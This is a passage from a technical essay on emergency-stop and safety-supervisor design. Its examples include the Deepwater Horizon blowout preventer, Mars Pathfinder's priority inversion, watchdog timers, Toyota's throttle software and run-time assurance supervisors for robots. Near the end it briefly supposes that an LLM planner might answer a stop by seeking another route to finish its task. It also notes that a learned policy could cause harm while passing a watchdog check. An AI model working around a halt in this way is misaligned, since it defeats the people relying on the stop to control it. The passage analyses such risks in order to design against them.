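The Chemical Safety Board bases its account on pressure records from the rig and calculations of how the pipe would behave. It could not rule out the rival explanations, partly because BP and Cameron, the blowout preventer's manufacturer, did not supply data it needed. On either account, an off-centre pipe prevented the ram from sealing the well, but the accounts differ on whether the deadman function worked on the night of the blowout. If the ram first closed on 22 April, the hidden faults in the pods are a likely reason it had not closed earlier.

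Even a straight pipe could have exceeded the blind shear ram's limits. For most of the drilling, the crew used pipe 6⅝ inches in diameter, which is beyond the manufacturer's current published limits for reliable cutting. The crew could cut such pipe with a stronger ram and then seal the well with the blind shear ram, but the deadman function could not carry out this sequence. On 20 April the pipe in the blowout preventer was 5½ inches in diameter and within the limits. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board nevertheless found that if the annular preventer had sealed as intended, the extra pressure would probably have stopped the ram from cutting even a centred pipe. Even a successful earlier attempt to control the well could therefore make the last resort less effective.

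### Devices that need energy to act

The robot cell's emergency stop is de-energise-to-act: it works by removing energy, so the operator notices a dead power supply immediately. The blowout preventer was energise-to-act, so although a loss of power helped to trigger the shutdown, carrying it out required charged batteries and stored hydraulic pressure. When a battery ran down, drilling continued as normal and nobody noticed.

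Some machines need the energise-to-act design because they have to do physical work to reach the safe state. Springs can stop a robot arm, but cutting a steel pipe takes far more force. The shear circuit used fluid at about 270 times atmospheric pressure. Similarly, a car's airbag has to inflate and a drone's emergency parachute has to open.

Another reason is that a false halt could do harm. The designers could have used an electric current to hold the shear valve closed, so that a power failure would release the stored pressure and shut the ram. The shutdown would then not have needed a battery to open the valve, but a blown fuse could have cut the drill pipe during routine work. Fire-protection systems that flood a room with gas often need an electrical signal to release it, for much the same reason.

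Designers can reduce the risk of hidden faults in an energise-to-act device by monitoring its wiring and energy supply. The blowout preventer could not report the condition of its batteries from the seabed. Measuring their voltage would not have been enough, because computer B's defective battery still read 8.4 volts with nothing connected during the onshore examination, close to the 8.7 volts of the healthy battery beside it. Monitoring the rig connection needed less than 2 milliamperes, but restarting the computer for an emergency needed 5.5 to 7 amperes. The defect became clear when testers applied a realistic load.

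### The probability of failure on demand

Engineers use the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) instead of PFH for a device that may go years without being needed. PFD depends on how often the device fails and how long each failure stays hidden. Proof tests limit that time by checking periodically for hidden failures.

Suppose a device has one channel and develops undetected dangerous failures at a rate λ per hour. A complete proof test every T hours finds any failure, and technicians repair it immediately. Just after a test, the probability that the device has failed is zero. After t hours it is approximately λ × t, provided that this number is small. The probability rises steadily to λ × T just before the next test, so its average is half that:

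PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

For example, if λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 57 years, a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours) gives a PFD of 0.0088, which means the device would fail in about one emergency out of 114. A monthly test (T ≈ 730 hours) lowers the PFD to 0.00073, or about one in 1,370.

If there are two independent channels and either can stop the machine, the device fails only when both have failed. The probability after t hours is λ² × t², and its average between tests is λ² × T² / 3. Adding the common-cause share β, as for the robot cell's contactors, gives:

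PFD ≈ (1 − β)² × λ² × T² / 3 + β × λ × T / 2

The table shows the results for the same failure rate, with β at 10% in the last row.

| Design | Yearly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 114 | 1 in 1,370 |
| Two fully independent channels | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Two channels with common-cause failures | 1 in 1,040 | 1 in 13,600 |

With yearly tests, the second channel would improve the device's PFD about 86-fold if all failures were independent, but common-cause failures reduce this to about ninefold. Monthly testing improves PFD by a further factor of 13, because more frequent tests shorten the time the device is out of action. More frequent tests made almost no difference to the PFH of the two contactors, because a common-cause failure counts once towards PFH, however soon someone discovers it.

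These calculations assume that each test can find every fault. Suppose the monthly test of the one-channel device can find only 70% of its dangerous failures, and the other 30% stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The PFD is then about 0.027, or one in 37. A complete test once a year would give a PFD about a third as high.

The formula also assumes that the device has no faults when it enters service. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that faults had compromised the blowout preventer's emergency systems before the crew lowered it to the Macondo well. λ does not include systematic failures, such as a wiring mistake during assembly.

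Process industries group values for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) into safety integrity levels (SILs). A Norwegian industry guideline requires blowout preventers to meet SIL 2, which means fewer than one failure in 100 activations, when sealing around a pipe or closing an open hole. It sets no required level for cutting a pipe and sealing the well. It suggests that SIL 2 may be achievable for this, but only if the pipe is within the ram's cutting capacity and no thick pipe joint is between the blades.

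### Testing the whole path

The crew regularly tested the blind shear ram by closing it, but they could do this with a low-pressure circuit intended for normal operations. The deadman function used a high-pressure circuit with a different valve. Routine tests therefore showed that the ram could move, but they never used the faulty valve.

Concern about draining the batteries discouraged tests of the deadman function. Engineering Services calculated that one complete activation would use about 1.5% of the 27-volt battery's capacity, and the manufacturer allowed 33 activations before replacement. Monthly tests would have used 12 of those a year, which seems reasonable for a test that could detect a failed pod.

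An ordinary test of the complete function could still have missed the faults, because any one of the four computers could close the ram even if the other three were not working. In 2014 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned that the tests required after the accident had this weakness, and that another blowout preventer with the same faults might pass them.

The manufacturer's factory procedure was more thorough. It tested each computer separately and removed the rig's power and hydraulic pressure in both orders. In the blue pod, removing hydraulic pressure first should have triggered the shutdown too early and exposed the wiring fault. Engineering Services found a 2007 record in which this pod appeared to pass the factory test. The steps were initialed, but the usual signature was missing, and the investigators could not explain the result.

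The yellow pod's valve opened when either coil received current alone but failed to open when both did, so testing each coil separately would not have revealed the fault. The manufacturer's instructions for refurbished valves called for testing each coil separately and then both together.

The same approach applies to a robot whose emergency stop is rarely pressed. In a category 1 stop, if the power cut has failed but the controlled braking still works, the robot stops normally and the fault stays hidden. The tester should press the physical button, check that the motors lose power, and then test the power cut without the controlled braking. If the button has two channels, the robot should stop when either one is triggered alone and when both are triggered together.

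The tester also has to reproduce the conditions of a real emergency. For a mobile robot, that means measuring the stopping distance with the heaviest permitted load, at full speed, on the steepest and most slippery floor it will use. If the brakes need a battery, the battery should be cold and near the end of its permitted life. The test should also include whatever the robot does just before an emergency stop. A robot that stops safely in a straight line may still tip over if it brakes while swerving to avoid someone.

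Oil companies do not regularly test whether a blind shear ram can cut pipe, because cutting can damage the ram. They rely on factory tests and the manufacturer's ratings. A robot's owner can usually test the real stop at full load, though this causes some brake wear and briefly interrupts work.

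## Mars Pathfinder's resets in 1997, and how a halt signal gets real priority

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and during the mission its computer began restarting without warning. The cause was a timing fault in which a low-priority task kept a high-priority one waiting. The same fault can delay a stop command in any robot whose halt channel runs through shared software.

The best-known account, *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997), summarises a conference talk and reports that each restart lost data. About a week later, Glenn Reeves, who had led the lander's software team, sent out a correction, *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997). He wrote that the lander kept the data it had already collected, but each restart cancelled the rest of that day's planned activities.

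### How an unimportant task blocked an important one

A single processor ran everything on the lander. Its operating system, VxWorks, gave each task a priority and always ran the highest-priority task that was ready. When a higher-priority task became ready, the system paused the current one.

Instrument data travelled over a shared bus in a cycle that repeated every 0.125 seconds, and two tasks managed this traffic. The scheduling task set up the next cycle and had a higher priority than every other task except one belonging to the operating system. The distribution task handed out the data that had just arrived, and its priority was just below that of the entry and landing task. In every cycle, the scheduling task checked that the distribution task had finished. The weather task had a much lower priority.

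Most tasks read the bus data from shared memory, but the weather task received its data through a message pipe. The operating system used a lock to protect a list connected with that pipe. Only one task can hold such a lock at a time, and any other task that needs it has to wait.

Reeves describes how the restarts happened:

1. The weather task took the lock, and the system paused it before it had finished releasing the lock.
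2. Several medium-priority tasks ran.
3. The distribution task started, tried to send new weather data through the pipe, and had to wait for the lock.
4. Medium-priority tasks ran again. They outranked the weather task, so it could not run and release the lock.
5. The scheduling task started, found that the distribution task had not finished, and declared an error that reset the computer.

Engineers call this priority inversion. The medium-priority tasks did not need the lock, but they still held up a task that outranked them.

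*A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999) attributes the reset to a watchdog, but that watchdog was a check inside the scheduling task, not a separate timer. A hardware timer renewed by the scheduling task would probably not have expired, because that task was still running on time.

Resetting was reasonable on the surface, where the lander stood still whether or not its computer was running, but less attractive during the approach to Mars. NASA (2013) recounts that shortly before the landing sequence, an unexpected message made engineers suspect that the spacecraft was running an old version of its software. They had barely ten minutes to send a reboot command, and the signal would take eleven minutes to arrive. The team had designed and tested the software to survive several resets in the atmosphere, but did not want to cause one unless certain it was necessary.

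### Diagnosis and repair from Earth

The lander's software included a tool that recorded the activity of tasks, messages and interrupts. It produced too much data to send to Earth, so the engineers repeated the lander's activities in the laboratory. The scheduling task already contained an instruction to save the recording when this error occurred, so they could test the flight software unchanged. They reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours, and the recording made the cause obvious.

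Priority inheritance fixed the problem. When a high-priority task has to wait for a lock, the task holding the lock temporarily receives the waiting task's priority. On Pathfinder, the weather task would outrank the medium-priority tasks until it released the lock, then return to its normal priority. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky had published an analysis of the method in 1990, according to Rapita Systems. VxWorks already offered priority inheritance, but its maker, Wind River, had left it off by default for this type of lock to improve performance.

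The available setting changed every lock of the same type, so the team asked Wind River to look for side effects and tested the whole system before changing the lander's software. The engineers then sent only the differences between the old and new software. Dr. Dobb's reports that the lander stored two copies of its software and that the team always kept one original intact in case a patch failed.

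The engineers had seen this fault before the landing but could not reproduce it. They gave it low priority because they knew the lander would recover by resetting. They had also tested only up to the highest data rates they expected, and the rates on Mars were higher. Reeves defends the decision to give the fault low priority, which seems right for a lander that could resume its work the next day. The same decision would be harder to defend for a robot's stop function, because a delay that occurs once a month may occur when someone is in the robot's way.

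### How long a halt task can wait

Engineers can calculate the longest time a task may take to finish, called its worst-case response time. Suppose a robot's stop command depends on a halt task that shares a processor with four other tasks. The halt task and one of the others, a logging task, both use a status record protected by a lock.

| Task, from highest to lowest priority | Processor time needed |
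|---|---|
| Motor control | 1 ms, every 5 ms |
| Sensor reading | 3 ms, every 20 ms |
| Halt task | 2 ms, when a stop request arrives |
| Route planning | up to 300 ms at a stretch |
| Logging | holds the lock for up to 1 ms |

The worst-case response time R is:

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / T<sub>j</sub>⌉ × C<sub>j</sub>

C is the halt task's processor time. B is blocking, the longest the halt task can wait for a resource held by a lower-priority task. The last term is interference from higher-priority tasks, each of which needs C<sub>j</sub> of processor time every T<sub>j</sub>. The brackets round up the number of runs.

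R appears on both sides because a longer wait gives the higher-priority tasks more chances to run. The engineer therefore starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing. With priority inheritance, B is 1 millisecond, so the first guess is C + B = 3 milliseconds. Motor control and sensor reading can each run once in that time, which raises R to 7. Motor control can run twice in 7 milliseconds, which raises R to 8. Repeating the calculation gives 8 again, so the halt task always finishes within 8 milliseconds.

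Without priority inheritance, route planning can interrupt logging while logging holds the lock. B then grows to 301 milliseconds, and the same calculation gives a response time of 469 milliseconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 1 centimetre in 8 milliseconds and 70 centimetres in 469 milliseconds.

Even the 469-millisecond wait assumes that route planning stops after 300 milliseconds. If planning gets stuck in a loop, or other medium-priority tasks take over from it, the wait has no upper limit. The halt task has higher priority than all of them, but that does not help while it is waiting for the lock.

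Priority inheritance limits each wait, but a halt task that uses several locks may have to wait for each one. A halt task that shares no locks with less important work is safer. The formula also requires the longest time each task can take, which is hard to establish on a processor that runs a large neural network. This is a good reason to put the halt task on a separate, simpler processor.

### Kinds of watchdog timer

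Pathfinder's check worked only while the processor, the operating system and the scheduling task were all running. A hardware watchdog timer can also react when they have stopped.

The simplest watchdog timer is a countdown that each heartbeat restarts. It detects a frozen program, but not one that skips part of its work and keeps sending the signal. For example, a fault might make a robot's control program skip its collision check and finish in 6 milliseconds instead of 20. The heartbeats would then arrive more often than usual, and each would restart the countdown before it ran out.

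A windowed watchdog rejects heartbeats that arrive too early as well as too late. With a window from 15 to 25 milliseconds, it would detect the skipped collision check. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, from In Compliance, describes versions that count timing errors and reset the computer only after several. Waiting for several errors reduces false halts, but the designer has to include the extra delay in the time budget.

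Software can also run its steps in the wrong order and still finish on time. To detect this, each step can add a marker to a list, and the program sends the heartbeat only if the list is complete and in order.

A question-and-answer watchdog sends the processor a number and must receive a particular reply within the time window. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes one of the company's timer chips, which uses eight-bit numbers. To work out the reply, the processor combines certain bits of the number into a new bit, shifts the existing bits along one place and adds the new bit at the end. The questions run through all 255 non-zero values in a scrambled order, so a program stuck repeating one old answer soon fails. A correct answer shows that the processor can still calculate, but a learned policy could steer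 an arm into someone while the processor answers every question correctly.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, limits the diagnostic coverage a designer can claim for each method. Analog Devices lists the maximum as low for a simple timer, medium for a windowed one, and high for a combination of timing and sequence checks. The first two ratings apply only to timers with their own clock.

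A watchdog timer built into the main processor chip may share the processor's clock, and if that clock stops, the countdown stops too. A shared power supply or damaged memory can also disable both the processor and the timer. In Compliance therefore recommends a timer outside the chip, with an independent clock and reliable power. On a processor with several cores, each core can have its own internal watchdog, while an external one monitors the whole system.

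### Choosing the timeout

The timeout has to be longer than the longest gap between heartbeats in normal operation, but short enough for the machine to stop before it causes harm.

Suppose the controller of a robot arm sends a heartbeat every 20 milliseconds. The interval varies slightly, which engineers call jitter, and reaches 45 milliseconds under heavy load. If the controller freezes, the arm could hit someone 500 milliseconds later. The halt channel takes 40 milliseconds and the arm needs 300 to stop, which leaves 500 − 40 − 300 = 160 milliseconds to detect the fault.

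The timeout must therefore be between 45 and 160 milliseconds. Setting it to 100 leaves a margin of 55 milliseconds against false halts and 60 against a late stop. The designer should assume the worst case, in which the controller freezes immediately after sending a heartbeat and the full timeout passes before the timer reacts.

The lower limit is only as reliable as the test that produced it. Pathfinder's engineers tested heavy loads and still underestimated conditions on Mars, so a designer should combine measurements with a worst-case calculation. Sometimes no timeout works. If the arm needed 450 milliseconds to stop, only 10 milliseconds would remain for detection, which is less than the normal gap between heartbeats. The designer would then have to slow the arm down, improve its brakes or keep people further away.

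Some watchdogs respond in two stages. In one example from In Compliance, the timer signals the processor after 100 milliseconds, and if that doesn't help, it cuts the power or communications after 500. On the robot arm, the second stage would come too late to protect anyone, so the first stage should remove torque from the motors. The computer can be restarted in the second stage. A restart alone may not stop the arm, because its motor drives could keep following the last command while the computer boots.

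### Toyota's throttle computer

A watchdog with a well-chosen timeout can still fail if the wrong part of the software sends the heartbeat. Experts said this, among other criticisms, about Toyota's throttle software in a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal 2007 crash. According to Koopman (2014), who testified as a software expert, the plaintiffs blamed the car's electronic throttle control and Toyota blamed driver error. The jury sided with the plaintiffs.

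Michael Barr, another expert witness, had spent about 18 months examining Toyota's code with a team of engineers. His *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* says that the engine computer had 24 tasks that were all supposed to keep running, and that a routine triggered by its regular timer tick renewed the watchdog. Such a routine interrupts whatever else is running, so it can continue after an important task has died. Michael Dunn's article *Toyota's killer firmware* (2013) makes the same point and says that ideally every active task should have to check in.

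Barr lists what happened when each task died. The watchdog caught one of the 24 deaths. Other protections responded to eight, some of them only after the driver moved a pedal, and 15 went undetected in at least one vehicle test. These 15 were not equally dangerous, because several of the tasks each controlled the spark for a single cylinder, and losing one would probably make the engine run badly rather than speed up.

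The most important task, which Barr calls Task X, calculated the throttle angle and contained the fail-safe modes. When it stopped running, another task could keep the throttle at the last commanded angle. In one test, a car set to 68 miles per hour accelerated to more than 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. A separate monitor chip could respond when the driver pressed the brake. But if the driver's foot was already on the brake when Task X stopped, the chip responded only after the driver lifted that foot completely.

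NASA engineers had already studied the throttle system for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and published their findings in 2011. They examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested vehicles, but found no evidence that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings that drivers reported. They considered whether an undetected software fault in the main processor could be the cause, but found no path in the code that would produce one.

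The U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results in February 2011, and its secretary said there was no electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. NASA was more cautious in its report, writing that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software was free of errors. Cummings (2010), in *Haven't found that software glitch, Toyota?*, had made a similar argument from experience on Pathfinder. During testing, a check on a simple calculation failed once and never again. The team eventually traced the failure to an operating-system bug that appeared only when an interrupt arrived at exactly the wrong moment.

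NASA reported that the processors had error-correcting memory, but Barr said the main processor's working memory had none and that NASA had received wrong information. Without error correction, a single changed bit could kill a task.

Barr's evidence that the watchdog was badly designed is strong, but his evidence that this caused the crash is weaker. He thought Task X had more likely than not died, but could not identify the specific defect with certainty. The vehicle tests show what can happen after a task dies, though they provide little evidence of how often tasks die on the road.

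A better design makes the heartbeat depend on every important task. Each task sets a flag when it completes a cycle, and a monitor renews the watchdog only if all the flags are set, then clears them. On a robot with a learned policy, one of the flags should show that the policy has processed a recent camera image. Otherwise the communication software could keep sending heartbeats, along with the last movement command, after the policy has frozen.

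### Four halt channels

Once the supervisor decides to stop the machine, the command still has to reach the motors. The table compares four ways of sending it.

| Halt channel | What can delay it | What can silence it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software message | Queues, locks, busy processor or network | Crash of the sender, receiver or messaging software |
| Non-maskable interrupt | Current instruction, stalled memory access, another such interrupt | Dead processor or clock, damaged interrupt routine |
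| Hardwired torque-off line | Relay or drive response time | Welded contact, short circuit, failed drive circuit |
| Safety protocol on a shared network | Traffic and retransmission, up to the timeout | Failure of the receiver's safety logic or of the torque cut-off it controls |

An ordinary message is easy to add and can carry detailed instructions, but it depends on much of the software that may have failed. A related approach is to build the stop into the controller itself. *er.autopilot 1.0* (Raji, Caporale and colleagues, 2023) describes a driverless racing car that reaches more than 75 metres per second. If the car strays too far from its planned path, its control software first reduces the target speed, then makes a soft stop, and finally brakes hard. The car can respond in proportion to the problem without waiting for a message from another program, but these checks stop working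 if the control software freezes.

An interrupt makes the processor suspend its current work and run a special routine. Software can temporarily block, or mask, most interrupts, but not a non-maskable one. A stop command sent as a non-maskable interrupt bypasses the task priorities that caused trouble on Pathfinder. The interrupt routine must not wait for a lock, however, because the interrupted program may hold that lock and cannot release it until the routine ends. A non-maskable interrupt also needs a working processor, so the two-stage watchdog follows it with a power cut.

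A hardwired line can remove torque without the main processor, and the dual-channel circuit of the industrial robot cell protects it against single faults. But the line carries too little information to make a robot put down a load before it loses torque, or steer away from a person while braking.

A safety protocol allows stop commands to share a network with ordinary data. It is designed for an unreliable network, so it adds information that lets the receiver detect errors. Sequence numbers reveal missing, repeated or out-of-order messages. A checksum, which the sender calculates from the contents, reveals corruption. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly scrambled message has about a one in four billion chance of passing. If no valid message arrives before the timeout, the receiver stops the machine.

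A steady stream of messages can still be out of date. Suppose a faulty network switch holds every message for half a second and then delivers them in order, 20 milliseconds apart. The sequence numbers and checksums are correct and the timeout never expires, but a stop command arrives half a second late. The receiver can detect the delay if messages include the time they were sent and both clocks agree. It can also send a changing number and require the sender to return it promptly.

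These checks limit how long the machine can keep running without a valid message, but they don't make the network faster. The designer has to include that full time limit when calculating the stopping distance, as with the radio link in the Siemens humanoid cell.

### Why a lost heartbeat should mean stop

The robot cell's emergency-stop circuit stops the machine when the circuit loses current, and a network can work the same way. The supervisor regularly sends permission to run, and the machine stops when that permission no longer arrives. The machine therefore stops even if the supervisor crashes and cannot send a stop message, just as it stops when a wire in the circuit breaks.

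The part that detects the silence must be able to stop the machine on its own, since it can no longer receive instructions. Halting on silence also makes false halts more likely, because a brief radio dropout looks the same as a failed supervisor. For a machine with only an active safe state, stopping may require a controlled landing or a balanced stance, which its local controller must be able to carry out alone.

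In *ZeloS*, Bohn, Siebenrock and colleagues (2025) apply this principle in both directions on a small research vehicle. ZeloS weighs 69 kilograms and has four drive modules, each with its own computer, battery, and driving and steering motors. The main computer sends commands to all four. Its builders put the safety functions close to the motors so that researchers can replace the driving software without interfering with those functions.

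Each drive module reports its condition to a central watchdog. If a module reports a fault, or an expected safety message does not arrive in time, the watchdog signals all four modules to stop. All four stop because a vehicle with one dead wheel and three driven ones could swerve.

Each module also monitors the commands from the main computer and halts on its own if they stop arriving. The modules cannot rely on the central watchdog in this case, because whatever disabled the main computer might also have disabled the watchdog or its connection to them.

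ZeloS also has a separate safe-torque-off system, which a person can trigger with a switch on the vehicle or a certified wireless emergency stop. It can stop the vehicle if a drive module's computer and its timeout check both freeze. However, removing torque does not apply the brakes, so the vehicle may roll some distance before it stops.

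## Two supervisors that override the main controller: an inspection robot and a fighter jet

Most of the stops described so far remove something the machine needs to operate, such as motor power or permission to run. A safety supervisor can also switch control to a second controller. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a complex main controller normally runs the machine. A simple, thoroughly checked backup controller takes over before the machine reaches a situation from which the backup could no longer recover it. Researchers have extended the idea to self-driving vehicles, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

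This approach is generally called run-time assurance. According to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), methods for verifying new kinds of controller have lagged years or even decades behind the controllers. Run-time assurance lets engineers use a new controller sooner, because they only have to verify the parts that guard it.

### When the backup takes over

A robot is in a permitted state if it isn't touching anything it should avoid. It is in a recoverable state if the backup controller could take over now and keep it in permitted states from then on. A robot driving at 1 metre per second towards a wall 10 centimetres away is in a permitted state, but not a recoverable one if it needs 25 centimetres to brake.

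The supervisor checks the machine at fixed intervals and applies this rule:

*The main controller stays in charge until the next check only if every state the machine could reach by then is recoverable. Otherwise the backup controller takes over now.*

The rule covers every state the machine could reach because the supervisor does not rely on the main controller's next command being sensible. Suppose the robot is driving towards the wall at its top speed v, its brakes slow it at a rate a, and a time t passes before a switch can take effect. The backup must take over when the distance to the wall falls to

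d = v × t + v² / (2a)

With v at 1 metre per second, a at 2 metres per second squared and t at 0.1 seconds, d is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres.

If the robot starts in a recoverable state, the rule ensures that it is still in one at the next check, and therefore at every check after that. This argument depends on the distance sensor, the braking figure and the switch, but not on how the main controller works, so the controller could be a neural network of any size.

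Engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance, or the supervisor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the machine's current state at every check. Simulation suits machines whose recoverable region is too complicated to store.

The tutorial also describes a gentler alternative, in which the supervisor changes the main controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. For example, it could limit the robot's speed towards the wall to 2 × (d − 0.05) metres per second, where d is the distance to the wall in metres. The robot would then slow smoothly, from at most 1 metre per second at 55 centimetres to at most 0.1 at 10 centimetres. It would never come closer than 5 centimetres, as long as its wheels followed the commanded speed closely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions, a mathematical tool for setting such limits, to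 an F-16 test aircraft called VISTA.

### Safe-ROS: a robot that must stop within 5 centimetres of an obstacle

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) presents a safety supervisor for robots that inspect nuclear sites. The researchers, from the University of Manchester, tried it on an AgileX Scout Mini, a small four-wheel-drive robot with a lidar. The robot runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used framework in which separate programs called nodes send each other messages.

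The main controller is standard ROS navigation software. It estimates the robot's position from lidar scans and a map, plans a path and sends velocity commands to the motors. Noise in the scans or an error in the estimated position can lead it too close to an obstacle. The supervisor therefore enforces a single rule: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. It works in four steps:

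1. A Java program receives each lidar scan and finds the shortest distance in it.
2. If that distance is below 5 centimetres, the program gives a software agent the belief "too close". A belief here is just an entry in a list.
3. The agent has one plan. When "too close" appears, it sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped".
4. An interceptor node between the navigation software and the motors normally passes on velocity commands unchanged. After a stop signal, it sends a velocity of zero instead.

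This is close to Simplex, with "send zero" as the backup controller. But in Simplex the switching distance grows with speed, while the Safe-ROS threshold is 5 centimetres at any speed.

### What the researchers proved

Benjumea and colleagues checked the agent with AJPF, a model checker, which is a program that explores every possible execution of another program. They translated the stopping rule into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and verified this property:

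*Whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.*

The agent adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it sends the stop signal, without checking whether the wheels have stopped turning. The property could therefore hold even while the robot rolls into a wall.

The model checker also needs a stand-in for the lidar. The version printed in the paper supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". If the complete version does the same, the property is true only because its condition, "too close", never arises. The model checker would then have added no evidence, although the agent's plan is short enough for a reader to see that it does what the researchers intended.

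The researchers verified the interceptor with Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier proves that each part of a program meets its stated conditions. They proved that the interceptor starts with no stop requested and that its stored request always matches the last message it received. They also proved that it outputs zero while a stop is requested and otherwise passes on each command unchanged.

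The interceptor on the robot is written in Python, and the Dafny version is a separate model of its core logic. A mistake that exists only in the Python program would not affect the proof.

Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, address the gap between a verified model and the code that runs. In their example, a person and a robot share a welding cell. They start with a probabilistic model of everything the person, the robot and the welder might do. One tool selects supervisor behaviour that keeps the risk within a set limit, and a second turns that behaviour into C++ code. Because the code generator is too hard to verify, they instead derive tests from the model to check the code.

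The test set is complete, so any code that behaves differently from the model fails at least one test, provided the code has the same number of internal states as the model and tests the same conditions. The researchers check this by analysing the code. They also propose running the tests on deliberately altered copies of the program to make sure the test equipment does not hide errors. Passing every test then amounts to a proof that the code matches the model. But if people enter the cell more often than the model assumes, a supervisor that matches the model will carry out a plan based on a wrong estimate of the risk.

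### What the simulation and laboratory tests showed

Benjumea and colleagues sent the Scout Mini to three inspection points and back, first in a simulated nuclear waste store. The supervisor stopped the robot so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot's paths out of unsafe areas. The supervisor still had to intervene several times afterwards, so the navigation software was not reliable enough on its own.

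In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions and pushed some towards the robot as it drove. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. Unlike the model checking, these tests included real lidar, message delays and brakes. The researchers do not report the number of runs, the robot's speed or its final distance from the obstacles. They did not deliberately introduce faults, but list doing so as future work.

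### Where the guarantee runs out

The rule requires the robot to stop "immediately", but the proved property only requires that it "eventually" believes it has stopped. AJPF cannot handle explicit time limits, so a delay of an hour would satisfy the property.

At 1 metre per second, the robot covers the 5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. A single slow component can take that long. *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, a forum post, describes a different guard for ROS robots that runs its loop 20 times a second and so steps in after about 50 milliseconds. Safe-ROS also has to pass the scan to the Java program, return the stop signal to ROS and brake the wheels. With a total delay of 50 milliseconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a robot could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were moving at about 0.36 metres per second or less.

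The printed code compares the raw lidar reading with a limit of 5 centimetres, but a lidar measures distance from its own position. If the lidar is in the middle of the robot, an obstacle could touch the bumper while the reading is still well above the limit, unless another part of the software corrects for the offset.

The supervisor and the main controller share the lidar and the computer, which makes them vulnerable to common-cause failure. If the lidar misses a thin pole, the navigation software may plan a path through it and the supervisor will not intervene. If the computer freezes, neither can send a command. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and say a finished system should have separate processors and redundant sensors.

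Judging from the published code rather than a test, the supervisor would probably also fail if the lidar stopped sending scans. The Java program checks the distance only when a new scan arrives, so without scans it never adds "too close", the agent never sends a stop signal, and the interceptor keeps passing on velocity commands. The navigation software might detect the missing scans and stop the robot, but then the robot's safety would depend on the part that the supervisor is meant to guard.

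As with lost heartbeats, the remedy is for the interceptor to pass on commands only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. Joe28965, a robotics forum user, recommends a similar "go" signal for ROS robots, so that the robot stays still if a node crashes. An interceptor protects the robot only if every command has to pass through it, and Joe28965 also warns that another program could send velocity commands straight to the motors.

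### Leaving the stopped state

According to the description of Safe-ROS, the robot resumes normal driving once no new stop signals arrive. Its stop therefore does not latch, unlike the emergency stop of a robot cell. If a technician standing in front of the robot steps aside to fetch a tool, the robot may set off again before the technician returns. A reading that flickers between 4.9 and 5.1 centimetres could also make the robot creep forwards in small jerks.

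The Dafny model, by contrast, holds the stop until it receives a message cancelling the request, which the printed agent code never sends. The proof therefore applies to a robot that stays stopped and does not cover the restart described in the text.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SafeGate, that takes the opposite approach. A large language model turns a spoken or written request into a plan for the robot, and a separate monitor checks a list of safety conditions before and after each action. If a condition fails, the monitor halts the robot and rejects every later action. The researchers call this halt state "absorbing" because no command from the planner can end it.

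An absorbing halt makes sense when a language model is in charge, because the model might otherwise respond to a stop by trying another way to finish the task. But the monitor then rejects helpful actions too, so a robot that halts while holding a pan of hot oil cannot put it down. The monitor checks only between actions, so if someone walks into the robot's path during a long movement, the monitor may not react until the movement ends.

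Obi and colleagues' main results are for an earlier stage of SafeGate, which decides whether to accept a request. In a benchmark of 230 requests, this stage accepted none of the 100 unsafe ones and 92.8% of the safe ones. They report that the monitor was useful on a real robot but give no figures.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that, with a similar supervisor, no command can reach the robot without going through two checks, assuming there is no other route to the robot. In 1,000 simulated trials, however, the supervisor blocked only 96.2% of unauthorised actions. This does not contradict the proof, because a check can wrongly approve a command.

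The supervisor also detected 61.3% of the violations that occurred while actions were under way. That figure is little evidence of how well real sensors would perform, because the researchers had set the simulated detectors to catch 60% on average.

### The F-16: a machine that cannot halt

Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping may leave an inspection robot beside a hazard, and they hope to make theirs drive back to a door. A fighter jet cannot stop in the air, so its safe state is to keep flying, under control and away from the ground.

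Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because they have fainted, lost their sense of which way is up or become absorbed in something else. Tight turns can make pilots faint by draining blood from the brain. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) reports 34 such F-16 crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

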